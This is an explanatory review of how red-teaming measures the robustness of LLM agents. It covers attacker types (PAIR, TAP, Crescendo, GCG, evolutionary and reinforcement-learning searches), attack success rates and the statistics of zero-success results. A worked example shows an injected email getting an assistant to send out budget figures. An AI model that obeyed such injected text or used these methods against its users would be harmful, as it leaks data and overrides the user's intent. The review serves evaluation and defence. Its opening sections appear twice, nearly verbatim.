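# Adequacy of prompted red-teaming for evaluating the robustness of LLM agents

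## What is tested, and what robustness means

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they learn of its faults before someone hostile does. Developers apply it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. Human testers can do this by typing messages and noting what goes wrong. Prompted red-teaming uses a second language model instead. An evaluator writes this model a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, telling it to attack the first model. The attacking model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, and its result is usually the share of attacks that worked. A low or zero share is hard to interpret.

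### An assistant that can send email

An agent is a language model that acts through tools or over several steps, together with the software and permissions around it. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the surrounding software runs when the model asks for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the loop: the agent takes in the current state of its surroundings, the model picks an action, the software executes it, and the result joins the material on which the model bases its next choice. In their notation,

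a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where f is the model, p the user's request, Tr the record of actions and results so far, and M the stored memory. The "~" means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to a safe action on Monday and an unsafe one on Tuesday. And the request, the tool results and the memory all feed one and the same choice.

An office assistant that reads its owner's email and can send replies might be asked to summarise the state of a project, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or answer an email with whatever information its sender wants (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). Suppose a stranger sends the owner an email containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the latest budget figures. A chatbot without tools that fell for this would only give the owner an odd summary, but the assistant can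 send email with the owner's permissions, so the figures may be sent out before anyone checks. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that an injected instruction can affect which tool the model selects, what it puts in the call, and how it interprets later results. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) points to an email-based attack of this kind for which Microsoft issued an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

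## What is tested, and what robustness means

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its faults before someone hostile does. Developers apply it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. Human testers can do this by typing messages and noting what goes wrong. In prompted red-teaming, a second language model does the attacking. An evaluator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, telling the second model to attack the first. The attacking model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, and it usually produces a success rate, the share of attacks that worked, which is hard to interpret when it is low or zero.

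### An assistant that can send email

An agent is a language model that acts through tools or over several steps, together with the software and permissions around it. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the surrounding software runs when the model asks for it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the loop: the agent takes in the current state of its surroundings, the model picks an action, the software executes it, and the result joins the material on which the model bases its next choice. In their notation,

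a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where f is the model, p the user's request, Tr the record of actions and results so far, and M the stored memory. The "~" means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to a safe action on Monday and an unsafe one on Tuesday. The request, the tool results and the memory also all feed one and the same choice.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists plausible requests to an office assistant that reads its owner's email and can send replies, such as summarising the state of a project, telling regular collaborators about a holiday, or answering an email with whatever information its sender wants. A stranger could email the owner a message that tells the assistant to forward the latest budget figures. A chatbot without tools that fell for this would only give the owner an odd summary, but the assistant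 can send email with the owner's permissions, so it may send the figures outside the organisation before anyone checks. Injected text can affect which tool the model selects, what it puts in the call and how it interprets later results (*The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026). Real products have had this fault. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) cites an email-based attack for which Microsoft issued an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

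*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that instructions and data in these applications share a single context window, the stretch of text the model processes at once, with no enforced boundary between them. The model resolves conflicts using learned rules of thumb. Banning it from following anything in an incoming email would not help much, since answering a sender's question means doing what the email asks.

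A test therefore targets the whole system: the model, system prompt, tools, filters and memory. A result for the model alone may not hold for the assistant built on it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer or operator forbids, written by the model's user. A prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an instruction it should not obey. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in a web page, a file or a tool result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate jailbreaks and injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" when the user works against the designer and "prompt injection" when an outsider works against the user.

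An employee who coaxes the office assistant into writing a fraudulent letter has jailbroken it. An employee who tells it to disregard the company's rule against mailing outside addresses has made a direct injection, and the stranger with the budget request has made an indirect one. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and Siu and colleagues distinguish them by whether the request could ever be legitimate. Mailing an outside address is fine in some other context, so that employee has only overridden a higher-ranking instruction, whereas the system may not write a fraudulent letter for anyone. An agent can therefore refuse every harmful request and still give way to a direct injection.

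Their definition of indirect injection requires that the instruction come from a source without authority and that the resulting action fail to serve the user's task. An oven temperature on a recipe site meets only the first condition, because an agent that follows it is serving the user's task.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies who the attackers are, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard advice for the older problem of inputs altered to make a classifier err. They divided the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argued that without one, a claim that a defence works is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computing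 effort among the things to specify.

The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues gives an example of a specified threat model, for an assistant much like the one described above. The goal was to make a simulated email assistant call its send function with a specified recipient and text. On the hardest level, the text had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. The 839 participants knew which defences were running and how the assistant selected emails to read, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the send function. They could not see the model's output, but they learned which partial objectives each submission had met. They controlled the subject and body of one email. There was no penalty for failed attempts, and participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases.

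Each of those choices affects the result. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have full access to the model's internals, those who see the scores behind each word, and those who see only the finished text. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, but they accept a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A hidden system prompt may not meet that standard, because users sometimes get agents to print it.

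### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack succeeds. The unit matters a great deal. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and test case i gives way to a single attempt with probability p_i, then over n test cases

expected ASR = (1/n) Σ p_i

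expected ASR@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published work that compares success over many tries with success in a single try. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but they sampled 392 replies per test case for theirs and only one for the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one unaltered 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, with the sampling set to be very random. That alone reached a success rate of 83%. The figure is somewhat inflated, since they judged many of those requests to be harmless, but it is still a high baseline for a sophisticated attack to beat.

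ASR also does not determine ASR@k. Suppose the average single-attempt success rate across ten test cases is 20%. If attacks always succeed on two of the cases and never on the other eight, ASR@50 is 20%. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success on every case, ASR@50 is nearly 100%. ASR@k matters to an attacker who can retry freely, and readers cannot tell from the average alone which case applies.

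The test also needs a judge, which can be a rule, a model or a person, to decide what counts as success. For the email assistant, a program can check whether the forbidden message was sent. For harmful advice, the judge is often another language model, and its errors affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts failures in the first system and undercounts them in the second.

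All of this makes success rates hard to compare on their own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, goes further and treats them as meaningless without a defined threat model.

### Average case and worst case

Reliability for ordinary users is an average. Robustness is the worst that an attacker within a stated threat model can achieve. Write F(x) for the probability that the target fails on input x, U for the inputs that ordinary users send, and A for the attacks that the threat model permits:

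average-case failure = E over x drawn from U of F(x)

worst-case failure = max over a in A of F(a)

An evaluator can estimate the average by sampling a few hundred typical requests, but can't find the maximum that way. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, yet someone deliberately searching for it may find it quickly. Similarly, an office assistant could handle a year of normal mail without error and still forward the budget to an attacker who words the request well.

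Nobody can try every attack in A, so a measured worst case is the worst among the attacks tried. In *PIPETTE* (2026), "worst-case ASR" is the highest of the rates that three attack methods reached on selected tasks. This is a sensible figure to report, but it is a lower bound on the true worst case, because a fourth method could raise it.

If the claim is that no attacker in A can make the assistant send an unauthorised email, one genuine success refutes it, whereas a failed attack rules out only one member of A. A claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time takes more than one success to refute, and an attack from outside A refutes neither claim. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the same point about computer security in general, where observation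 can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure.

Herley's main complaint, though, is that if nothing can show a system to be secure, nothing can refute a claim that it is insecure. He reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not prove the password safe, and no number of further years would refute a critic who called it unsafe. Similarly, when a red-teaming exercise finds no successful attack, a critic can always say that a better attacker would have got in. That claim is worth arguing about only once the critic specifies which attacker, with what access and what budget.

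### Four properties of an attacker

People often contrast prompted attackers with adaptive ones. The contrast runs together four separate properties.

One way attackers differ is in where their skill comes from. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes a prompted attacker, which is given an email assistant's system prompt and asked to write an email that will make the assistant send something without permission. A trained attacker has had its weights changed for the task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that started as a copy of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and then trained against a series of defending models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) isolates this difference by comparing a small model trained to attack with the same model only prompted to do so. The skill can also come from people.

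Attacks also differ in whether the attacker adapts, that is, changes its method in response to the target's defence or replies. A static attack set does not adapt, because it is a list fixed in advance and replayed against every target. Some attackers optimise, running a search that repeatedly improves a numerical score of success. An attack can arrive in a single message or unfold over several turns of one conversation.

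A prompted attacker can be adaptive, multi-turn or optimising. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which prompted models see how the target answered their earlier attempts and change their approach. These attacks are adaptive, but they are not multi-turn in the sense used here, because the target starts a fresh session each time. The paper's subtitle nevertheless uses the word "multi-turn". Crescendo, an older attack that the paper describes, escalates gradually within one conversation. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to write and mutate attacks and keep the variants that score well, so their attacker is both prompted and optimising.

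| Attacker | Source of skill | Adapts | Optimises a score | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told once to write an attack, no feedback | Prompt | No | No | No |
| Attackers of Jain and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Crescendo, automated version | Prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary search of Wei and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues | Training | Yes | Yes | No |
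| Contestants of Abdelnabi and colleagues | People | Yes | No | No |
| The contestants' emails, replayed on later models | People | No | No | No |

The bottom two rows contain the same emails, but a person could read the feedback and try again only during the contest, not in the replay. So neither "human red-teaming" nor "prompted" is enough to tell a reader whether the attacker could adapt to feedback, and a weak result from the attacker in the top row doesn't show how the attackers in the other three rows would do.

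*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) interprets a null result cautiously. Hand-written attacks on web-browsing agents succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts on each model. The researchers then ran an automated attacker that searches for effective strings of text within a fixed budget of queries and money. They declined to conclude that attackers of that family cannot succeed, since a fully trained version with far more queries might. A null result from a prompted attacker is even less certain. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model finds only the attacks it is able to write, and that it may refuse to write some. A refusal by the attacker and a sound defence in the target are both counted as failed attacks, so a null result could mean either that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak.

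## How the different attackers search

How strongly a failed attack suggests that an agent is robust depends on how the attacker searched. Some search methods need far more access to the target than an outsider would have.

### Lists, single attempts and repeated tries

A static attack set is the simplest attacker. The evaluator sends each entry to the target once, and a judge marks the replies. This requires no access beyond the ability to send text. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that others could analyse or replay. A fixed list makes it easy to compare targets, but developers can read it too. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, expect that developers have already patched the famous jailbreaks of two years earlier. A good score on an old list may only mean that the target was trained on it.

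Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a model write the test questions. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, as both attacker and target. They gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and it continued the text, eventually producing 500,000 different questions. According to a classifier trained to detect offensive language, 3.7% of these drew an offensive reply from the target. Although that rate is low, it amounts to 18,444 failures found without anyone writing the questions by hand.

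In a variant, the attacker's prompt also contained five of the earlier questions. The sampling favoured questions that had worked, with

probability of inclusion ∝ e^(r/T)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 had about 3,000 times the chance of one with r = 0.1. This raised the share of offensive replies without any change to the attacker's weights, and the questions stayed about as varied as before.

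A plain prompted attacker today is a model whose system prompt states a goal and describes the target, perhaps with a few examples. The evaluator sends whatever the model writes to the target. If there is only one attempt, the attacker gets no feedback. The test then takes only a couple of model calls and a judgement, but it measures only how the target handles the first attack the model happens to write.

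In repeated sampling, or Best-of-N, the program sends an attack, checks the reply and tries again until an attempt works or it has used up N attempts. It can resend the same message and rely on randomness in the target's replies, or make small random changes to the message, such as to its spelling or capitalization. As with ASR@k, even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a substantial chance of at least one success over many attempts. If the target always picks its most probable next word, resending the same message produces the same reply, so the attacker has to vary the message. Repeated sampling also doesn't help much with finding an attack that the attacking model would write only once in ten million tries.

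### Propose, score, select, update

The remaining methods learn from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues describe them all as a loop that proposes candidate attacks, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever generates the next candidates. They fit human red-teamers into the same scheme. In their contest, participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and edited the attempts that had worked best.

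In the office assistant example, the attacker is a stranger who can only send the assistant email and wants it to send the budget figures to an outside address. The evaluator runs a copy of the assistant in a test environment. A critic model reads the copy's actions and scores each email from 0 to 10, giving a 10 only if the figures were actually sent out.

In round one, the attacking model proposes four emails. One contains a bare command, and another gives the same command in a senior colleague's name. A third presents the transfer as a step the assistant must complete before finishing its owner's task, and the last hides the command in a long newsletter. The assistant ignores the bare command and the newsletter, which score 0. It mentions the colleague's request in its summary, which scores 2. In response to the third email, it looks up the budget file and then asks its owner whether to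 continue, which scores 5. The program keeps the emails that scored 2 and 5 and adds them to the attacker's prompt, with a record of what the assistant did.

In round two, the attacker can see that the assistant stopped to ask a question. It proposes four variants of the email that scored 5, each giving a different reason why the owner has already agreed. Two do worse than that email, one leads to the same question, and the fourth gets the assistant to send the file. A program confirms that the message left the test mailbox, and the loop stops.

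If the judge had reported only success or failure, all four emails in round one would have scored zero, and the attacker couldn't have known which was closest to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues say their own search would become essentially random with only a binary score, so they also give the attacker the target's output and a critic's rating.

### Refinement and tree search

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) runs the loop with one candidate at a time. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker a system prompt with the goal and some examples. The attacker writes a message and a short assessment of how it improves on the last one. The target answers without seeing any earlier attempts, and a judge returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 otherwise. If the score is 0, the message, reply and score are added to the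 attacker's chat history and it tries again. N of these streams run in parallel, and each stops when it succeeds or reaches K rounds. The usual setting was N = 30 and K = 3, so at most 90 queries per request. The streams use three different system prompts, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Against Vicuna, a small open model, finding a jailbreak took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average.

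PAIR is known for refining its prompts, but with thirty streams of three rounds each, it mostly makes fresh starts. Chao and colleagues found that a jailbreak was most likely on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength against the weak targets of 2023 may therefore have come from sampling rather than refinement.

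Its judge also made the search look less successful than it was. The researchers chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it rarely called a harmless reply a jailbreak, but it missed 47% of the replies that a majority of three human annotators labeled as jailbreaks. After each miss, the attacker keeps searching even though it has already succeeded.

PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use PAIR as a baseline. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) cites PAIR success rates of 93% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 38.5% on GPT-5.2 and 13% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

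Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extends PAIR from a single chain to a tree. At each round the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before they reach the target, the rest go out, and the evaluator scores the replies. The best prompts survive to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on the method, writes the last step as

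S_{t+1} = the W highest-scoring prompts among the valid candidates at round t

where a candidate is valid if it is still about the original goal, and scores run from 0 to 10.

Mehrotra and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. Without branching, when the program tried only one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method, but the number of queries nearly doubled. Against GPT-4, the full method succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. However, because the program keeps only the top scorers, it discards any prompt that scores badly now but would have worked after two more edits.

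### Escalation within a conversation

PAIR and TAP look for a single message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which spreads the attack over a conversation. It opens with an innocent question related to the goal. Each later message refers to something the target has just written and asks for a little more. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They think it works because models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, particularly text they generated themselves. A filter that checks only the user's messages will find little to flag.

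If the target refuses, the attacker backtracks by deleting the refused message and the refusal, rewriting the message and continuing from the same point. The refusal therefore doesn't affect the target's later replies. In the manual tests, the researchers edited messages where the chat product allowed it and otherwise started again, making at most four attempts per task. In an automated version, a model writes each question using the target's last reply and feedback on that reply's quality and whether it was a refusal. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) gives typical limits of ten turns and ten backtracks per attempt for a later implementation.

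Crescendo escalates over a conversation, so it suits an employee who chats with the office assistant. A stranger who can place only one email in the mailbox cannot use it unless the assistant replies to strangers. An evaluator who allows backtracking assumes that a real attacker can also rewrite the conversation, which many programming interfaces allow but some products do not.

### Gradient search over tokens

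Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, works on the target's internals instead. It adds a short string to a forbidden request and adjusts the string token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The quantity it tries to lower is

L(s) = −log P(t | q, s)

where q is the request, s the added string, and t a chosen opening for the reply, such as a phrase that agrees to help. L is small when the target is likely to begin with t. For an agent, t could be the text of a tool call.

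At each step, the program computes the gradient of L, which estimates how L would change if a different token stood at each position. It uses these estimates to pick candidate swaps, runs the target on each one, and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues describe a standard run as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Chao and colleagues found that this took 1.8 hours and 72 GB of graphics memory on the same small model that PAIR broke in half a minute.

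GCG needs the target's weights, so a company that rents its model from a vendor can't run GCG on its own assistant. It could run GCG on an open model and reuse the resulting string, but Chao and colleagues found that strings made for Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 4% of the time, compared with 27% for PAIR's prompts. The strings are usually gibberish, so a filter that blocks improbable text stops most of them. GCG also optimizes for an agreeable opening, after which the target can still decline.

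In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work with ordinary text. Work on gradient attacks has continued, though, and Yuan and colleagues mention Claudini, a 2026 project that uses automated research to improve them.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attacker keeps a population of attacks, alters some of them, and builds the next generation from the better ones. Older versions randomly changed characters or swapped words. Current ones usually use a language model to rewrite the attacks, so the attacker is still a prompted model, run inside a search program.

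Nasr and colleagues' version has a controller that stores past attempts and selects which to show the rewriting model. That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns eight new candidates at a time, and the scorer runs each one on the target. The controller sorts attempts into cells by length and diversity and keeps only the best in each cell. A long email can therefore survive even if shorter ones score higher, which keeps the stored attempts from all becoming copies of one early success. The search had a limit of 800 queries per scenario and usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

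Pai and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Their program starts from more than 128,000 existing attacks, grouped by similarity, and chooses each step based on the last attempt's score out of 100. Below 50, it jumps to a different part of the collection. From 50 to 80, it looks for similar prompts, and from 80 upwards it rewrites the prompt more aggressively. At 100, it treats that weakness as exhausted and moves elsewhere. The program also sends harmless requests and penalises refusals of them, since an agent that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly secure.

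To test whether jumping and rewriting both matter, they ran the full program and two reduced versions for ten steps each. The average score was 79.8 for the full version, 54.8 with rewriting alone and 42.9 with jumping alone. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the target, judge and rewriter.

AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues' system, evolves the program that generates attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier red-teaming systems with their success rates and writes several new ones in code. The researchers test these on a small set of requests, evaluate the best one fully and add it to the archive. A shared memory of failed prompts keeps later systems from repeating them. Within six generations, this produced a system that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with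 60% for the best hand-designed method they cite. Systems evolved on small open models reached 88% on GPT-5.2 without further tuning, compared with the 38.5% cited for PAIR. The baseline figures for the commercial models come from another group's paper, so some of that gap may reflect differences in set-up.

AgenticRed depended heavily on the two designs in its initial archive. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, the search stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 was free to write any program, but all ten generations used attack templates and the same genetic operations. The search seems to be very good at recombining published ideas but much less able to go beyond them.

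### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the update step changes the attacker's weights. The model writes an attack, the target replies, a scoring function turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues already did this in 2022. Their reward was

R(x, y) = −log(1 − r(x, y))

where x is the question, y the reply, and r the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 at r = 0.5 and 4.6 at r = 0.99, so it strongly favours replies about which the classifier is nearly certain. An output without a question mark received −3.

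The trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the untrained one. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking what someone would do if they were invisible tended to work. It was much better at breaking this one chatbot, but the success rates alone don't show that it had largely stopped testing for other faults.

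Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the usual objective as

maximise E[h(x, y)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here h is the classifier's probability that the exchange is harmful, p_θ the attacker in training, and p_ref the model it started from. KL measures how far the attacker's output has moved from that model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without this term the attacker could end up producing a single high-scoring string, or text that no person would write. The best attacker under this objective is

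p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(E[h(x, y)] / β)

Since h is at most 1, the formula also implies that training can raise the odds of a successful attack relative to a useless one by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 if β is 0.1. An attack that the starting model would write once in a trillion times would therefore still be too rare to find after training, however well it would work.

Yun and colleagues try to prevent the collapse onto one pattern by changing the target. At intervals they train it to refuse the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop earning a reward. They also reset the attacker to its starting weights, and it has to find something new. They compared this attacker with an ordinarily trained one by testing each on a target hardened with the other's attacks. Theirs succeeded 31.28% of the time and the ordinary one 0.07%, and their method used 6% more computing.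 The method is meant for collecting varied training data. An evaluator who wants a success rate for the original target would have to run the collected attacks on it, since the later rounds attack an altered model.

Nasr and colleagues train an attacker that also revises each attack over five rounds, using the target's output and score. It runs 32 such sessions per test case, for a total of 160 attempts. For several defences, the score depended on the probability the target assigned to the desired words, which many commercial services do not provide. In one case the attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, since models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed very little about the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand.

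Training is also hard to start. Nearly every early attempt against a well-defended target gets no reward, so the attacker has little to learn from, while an attacker trained on a weak target tends to overfit to it, as Yuan and colleagues note.

### How prompted attackers fail

Developers train most capable models to refuse harmful requests, which can include requests to write attacks. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three different attackers. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of requests and Vicuna itself on 78%, but GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, succeeded on only 69%. The researchers suspect that safety training lowered GPT-3.5's score, but they also had more trouble getting it to follow the required output format and did not separate the two causes. Judges can refuse as well. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that the target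 had completed a forbidden task but declined to record a success because doing so would violate its rules. They added a second judge to review the first judge's reasoning.

If the attacker model refuses to write an attack, feedback from the target doesn't help, because the target never receives an attack. Sampling repeatedly helps if the attacker refuses only some of the time. Otherwise the evaluator needs a different attacker model or a trained one. Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for their reinforcement learning.

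An attacker can also drift into cooperating with the target. It may soften its request a little each round until the target can grant it without doing any harm. The attacker of the office assistant might end up asking for a public summary of the company's finances. TAP guards against this by checking that each prompt is still about the original goal. Long conversations may add to the drift, since the attacking model was usually trained as a helpful assistant itself and can start helping with whatever the target is discussing. Feedback makes drift worse if the judge rewards any compliant reply, and reduces it if the judge compares the reply with the original goal. Fresh starts limit how far the attacker can drift in any one conversation.

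Repetition is harder to fix. Role-play prompts accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes against Vicuna. Drawing more samples from the same prompt mostly varies the wording, and rewarding success can make the repetition worse, as the questions about invisibility showed. Methods that deliberately favour difference help, such as the cells in the evolutionary search, a set of personas, or a target against which old attacks stop earning reward. Even then, models may still try different kinds of attack from those people try. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker and at most 19% from the trained ones.

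Some attackers stop too soon, either because the program allows only a few rounds or because the attacking model concludes that the target is secure. When Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on models without added defences, the median successful search needed 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. With a limit of 20 queries, the search would have found most of its eventual successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro but fewer than half on GPT-5 Mini, making GPT-5 Mini look safer than it was. Evaluators can fix this by having the program, rather than the attacking model, end the search. Extra rounds help less once an attacker keeps repeating similar attempts, so the remaining budget is then better used to start new searches.

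| Method | Access needed | Feedback | Cost | Diversity | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack set | Send text | None | One query per entry | Fixed by the list | New attacks; faults peculiar to this target |
| Single prompted attempt | Send text | None | A few model calls | Low | Whatever the attacker refuses to write or would not write first |
| Best-of-N | Send text many times | Success or failure | Up to N queries | Small variations | Attacks the attacker almost never writes |
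| PAIR | Send text, read replies | Reply and score | Up to 90 queries at the usual setting | Many starts, few styles | Attacks that need long development |
| TAP | Send text, read replies | Reply and graded score | About 29 queries per request on GPT-4 | Several branches | Ideas that score badly at first |
| Crescendo | Hold a conversation, ideally with editing | Replies, refusals and score | Ten turns and ten backtracks in one set-up | Varies with the target's replies | Channels that carry only one message |
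| GCG | The target's weights | Gradient of the loss | About 256,000 queries | Many strings, mostly gibberish | Persuasion in ordinary language |
| Evolutionary search | Send text, read replies or tool calls | Text and graded score | Up to 800 queries for Nasr and colleagues | High if the program protects variety | Ideas far from the starting collection |
| Reinforcement learning | Send text, sometimes see word probabilities | Reward | A training run; 160 attempts per case for Nasr and colleagues | Tends to collapse | Attacks the starting model almost never writes; harms the reward misses |

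## What a clean result can and cannot prove

Suppose a prompted attacker writes 300 emails to the office assistant, and none of them gets it to send out the budget figures. The assistant may be very hard to fool, or it may fail once in a few hundred attempts and have been lucky. Statistics can put an upper limit on its plausible failure rate, but only against that attacker, and only if the 300 emails were independent tests.

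### No successes in n attempts

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

P(all n attempts fail) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

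because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 300, the bound is 1%. If the assistant then goes through 100,000 sessions that each contain one attack of the same kind, the clean test is compatible with about 1,000 leaks.

A clean run on a public test set cannot rule out a low failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the upper bound for AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. After a clean run, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items, the bound is one in 701. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts.

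The bound applies to an average over the emails that this attacker tends to write, and a better attacker writes different ones. In Kaur's extreme case, all the target's failures come from inputs that the tester almost never tries and the real attacker almost always tries. The tester then gets a clean result, but the real attacker succeeds nearly every time. Running the same attacker 300,000 times instead of 300 would do little to solve this problem.

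Kaur also compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with a sample of 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were a little over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows little about attackers, who don't write like ordinary users either. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would require a large public collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

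### Attempts that resemble each other

Prompted attackers tend to write variations on a few ideas. If one email in a family of paraphrases fails, the others will probably fail too, so they add less information than their number suggests. The usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

where m is the number of attempts in each family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Suppose the 300 emails are really 15 ideas in 20 wordings each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 300 emails are worth about 29 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

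Kaur warns that this method is rough, since the correction was designed for the variance of an average and not for the chance of seeing no successes. With a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, the bound for the same numbers is about 5.5%. If the wordings within a family always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 15 trials and the bound would be 18%. The bound therefore depends heavily on ρ, which can't be estimated from a clean result because there are no successes that could cluster. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, or assume a pessimistic value.

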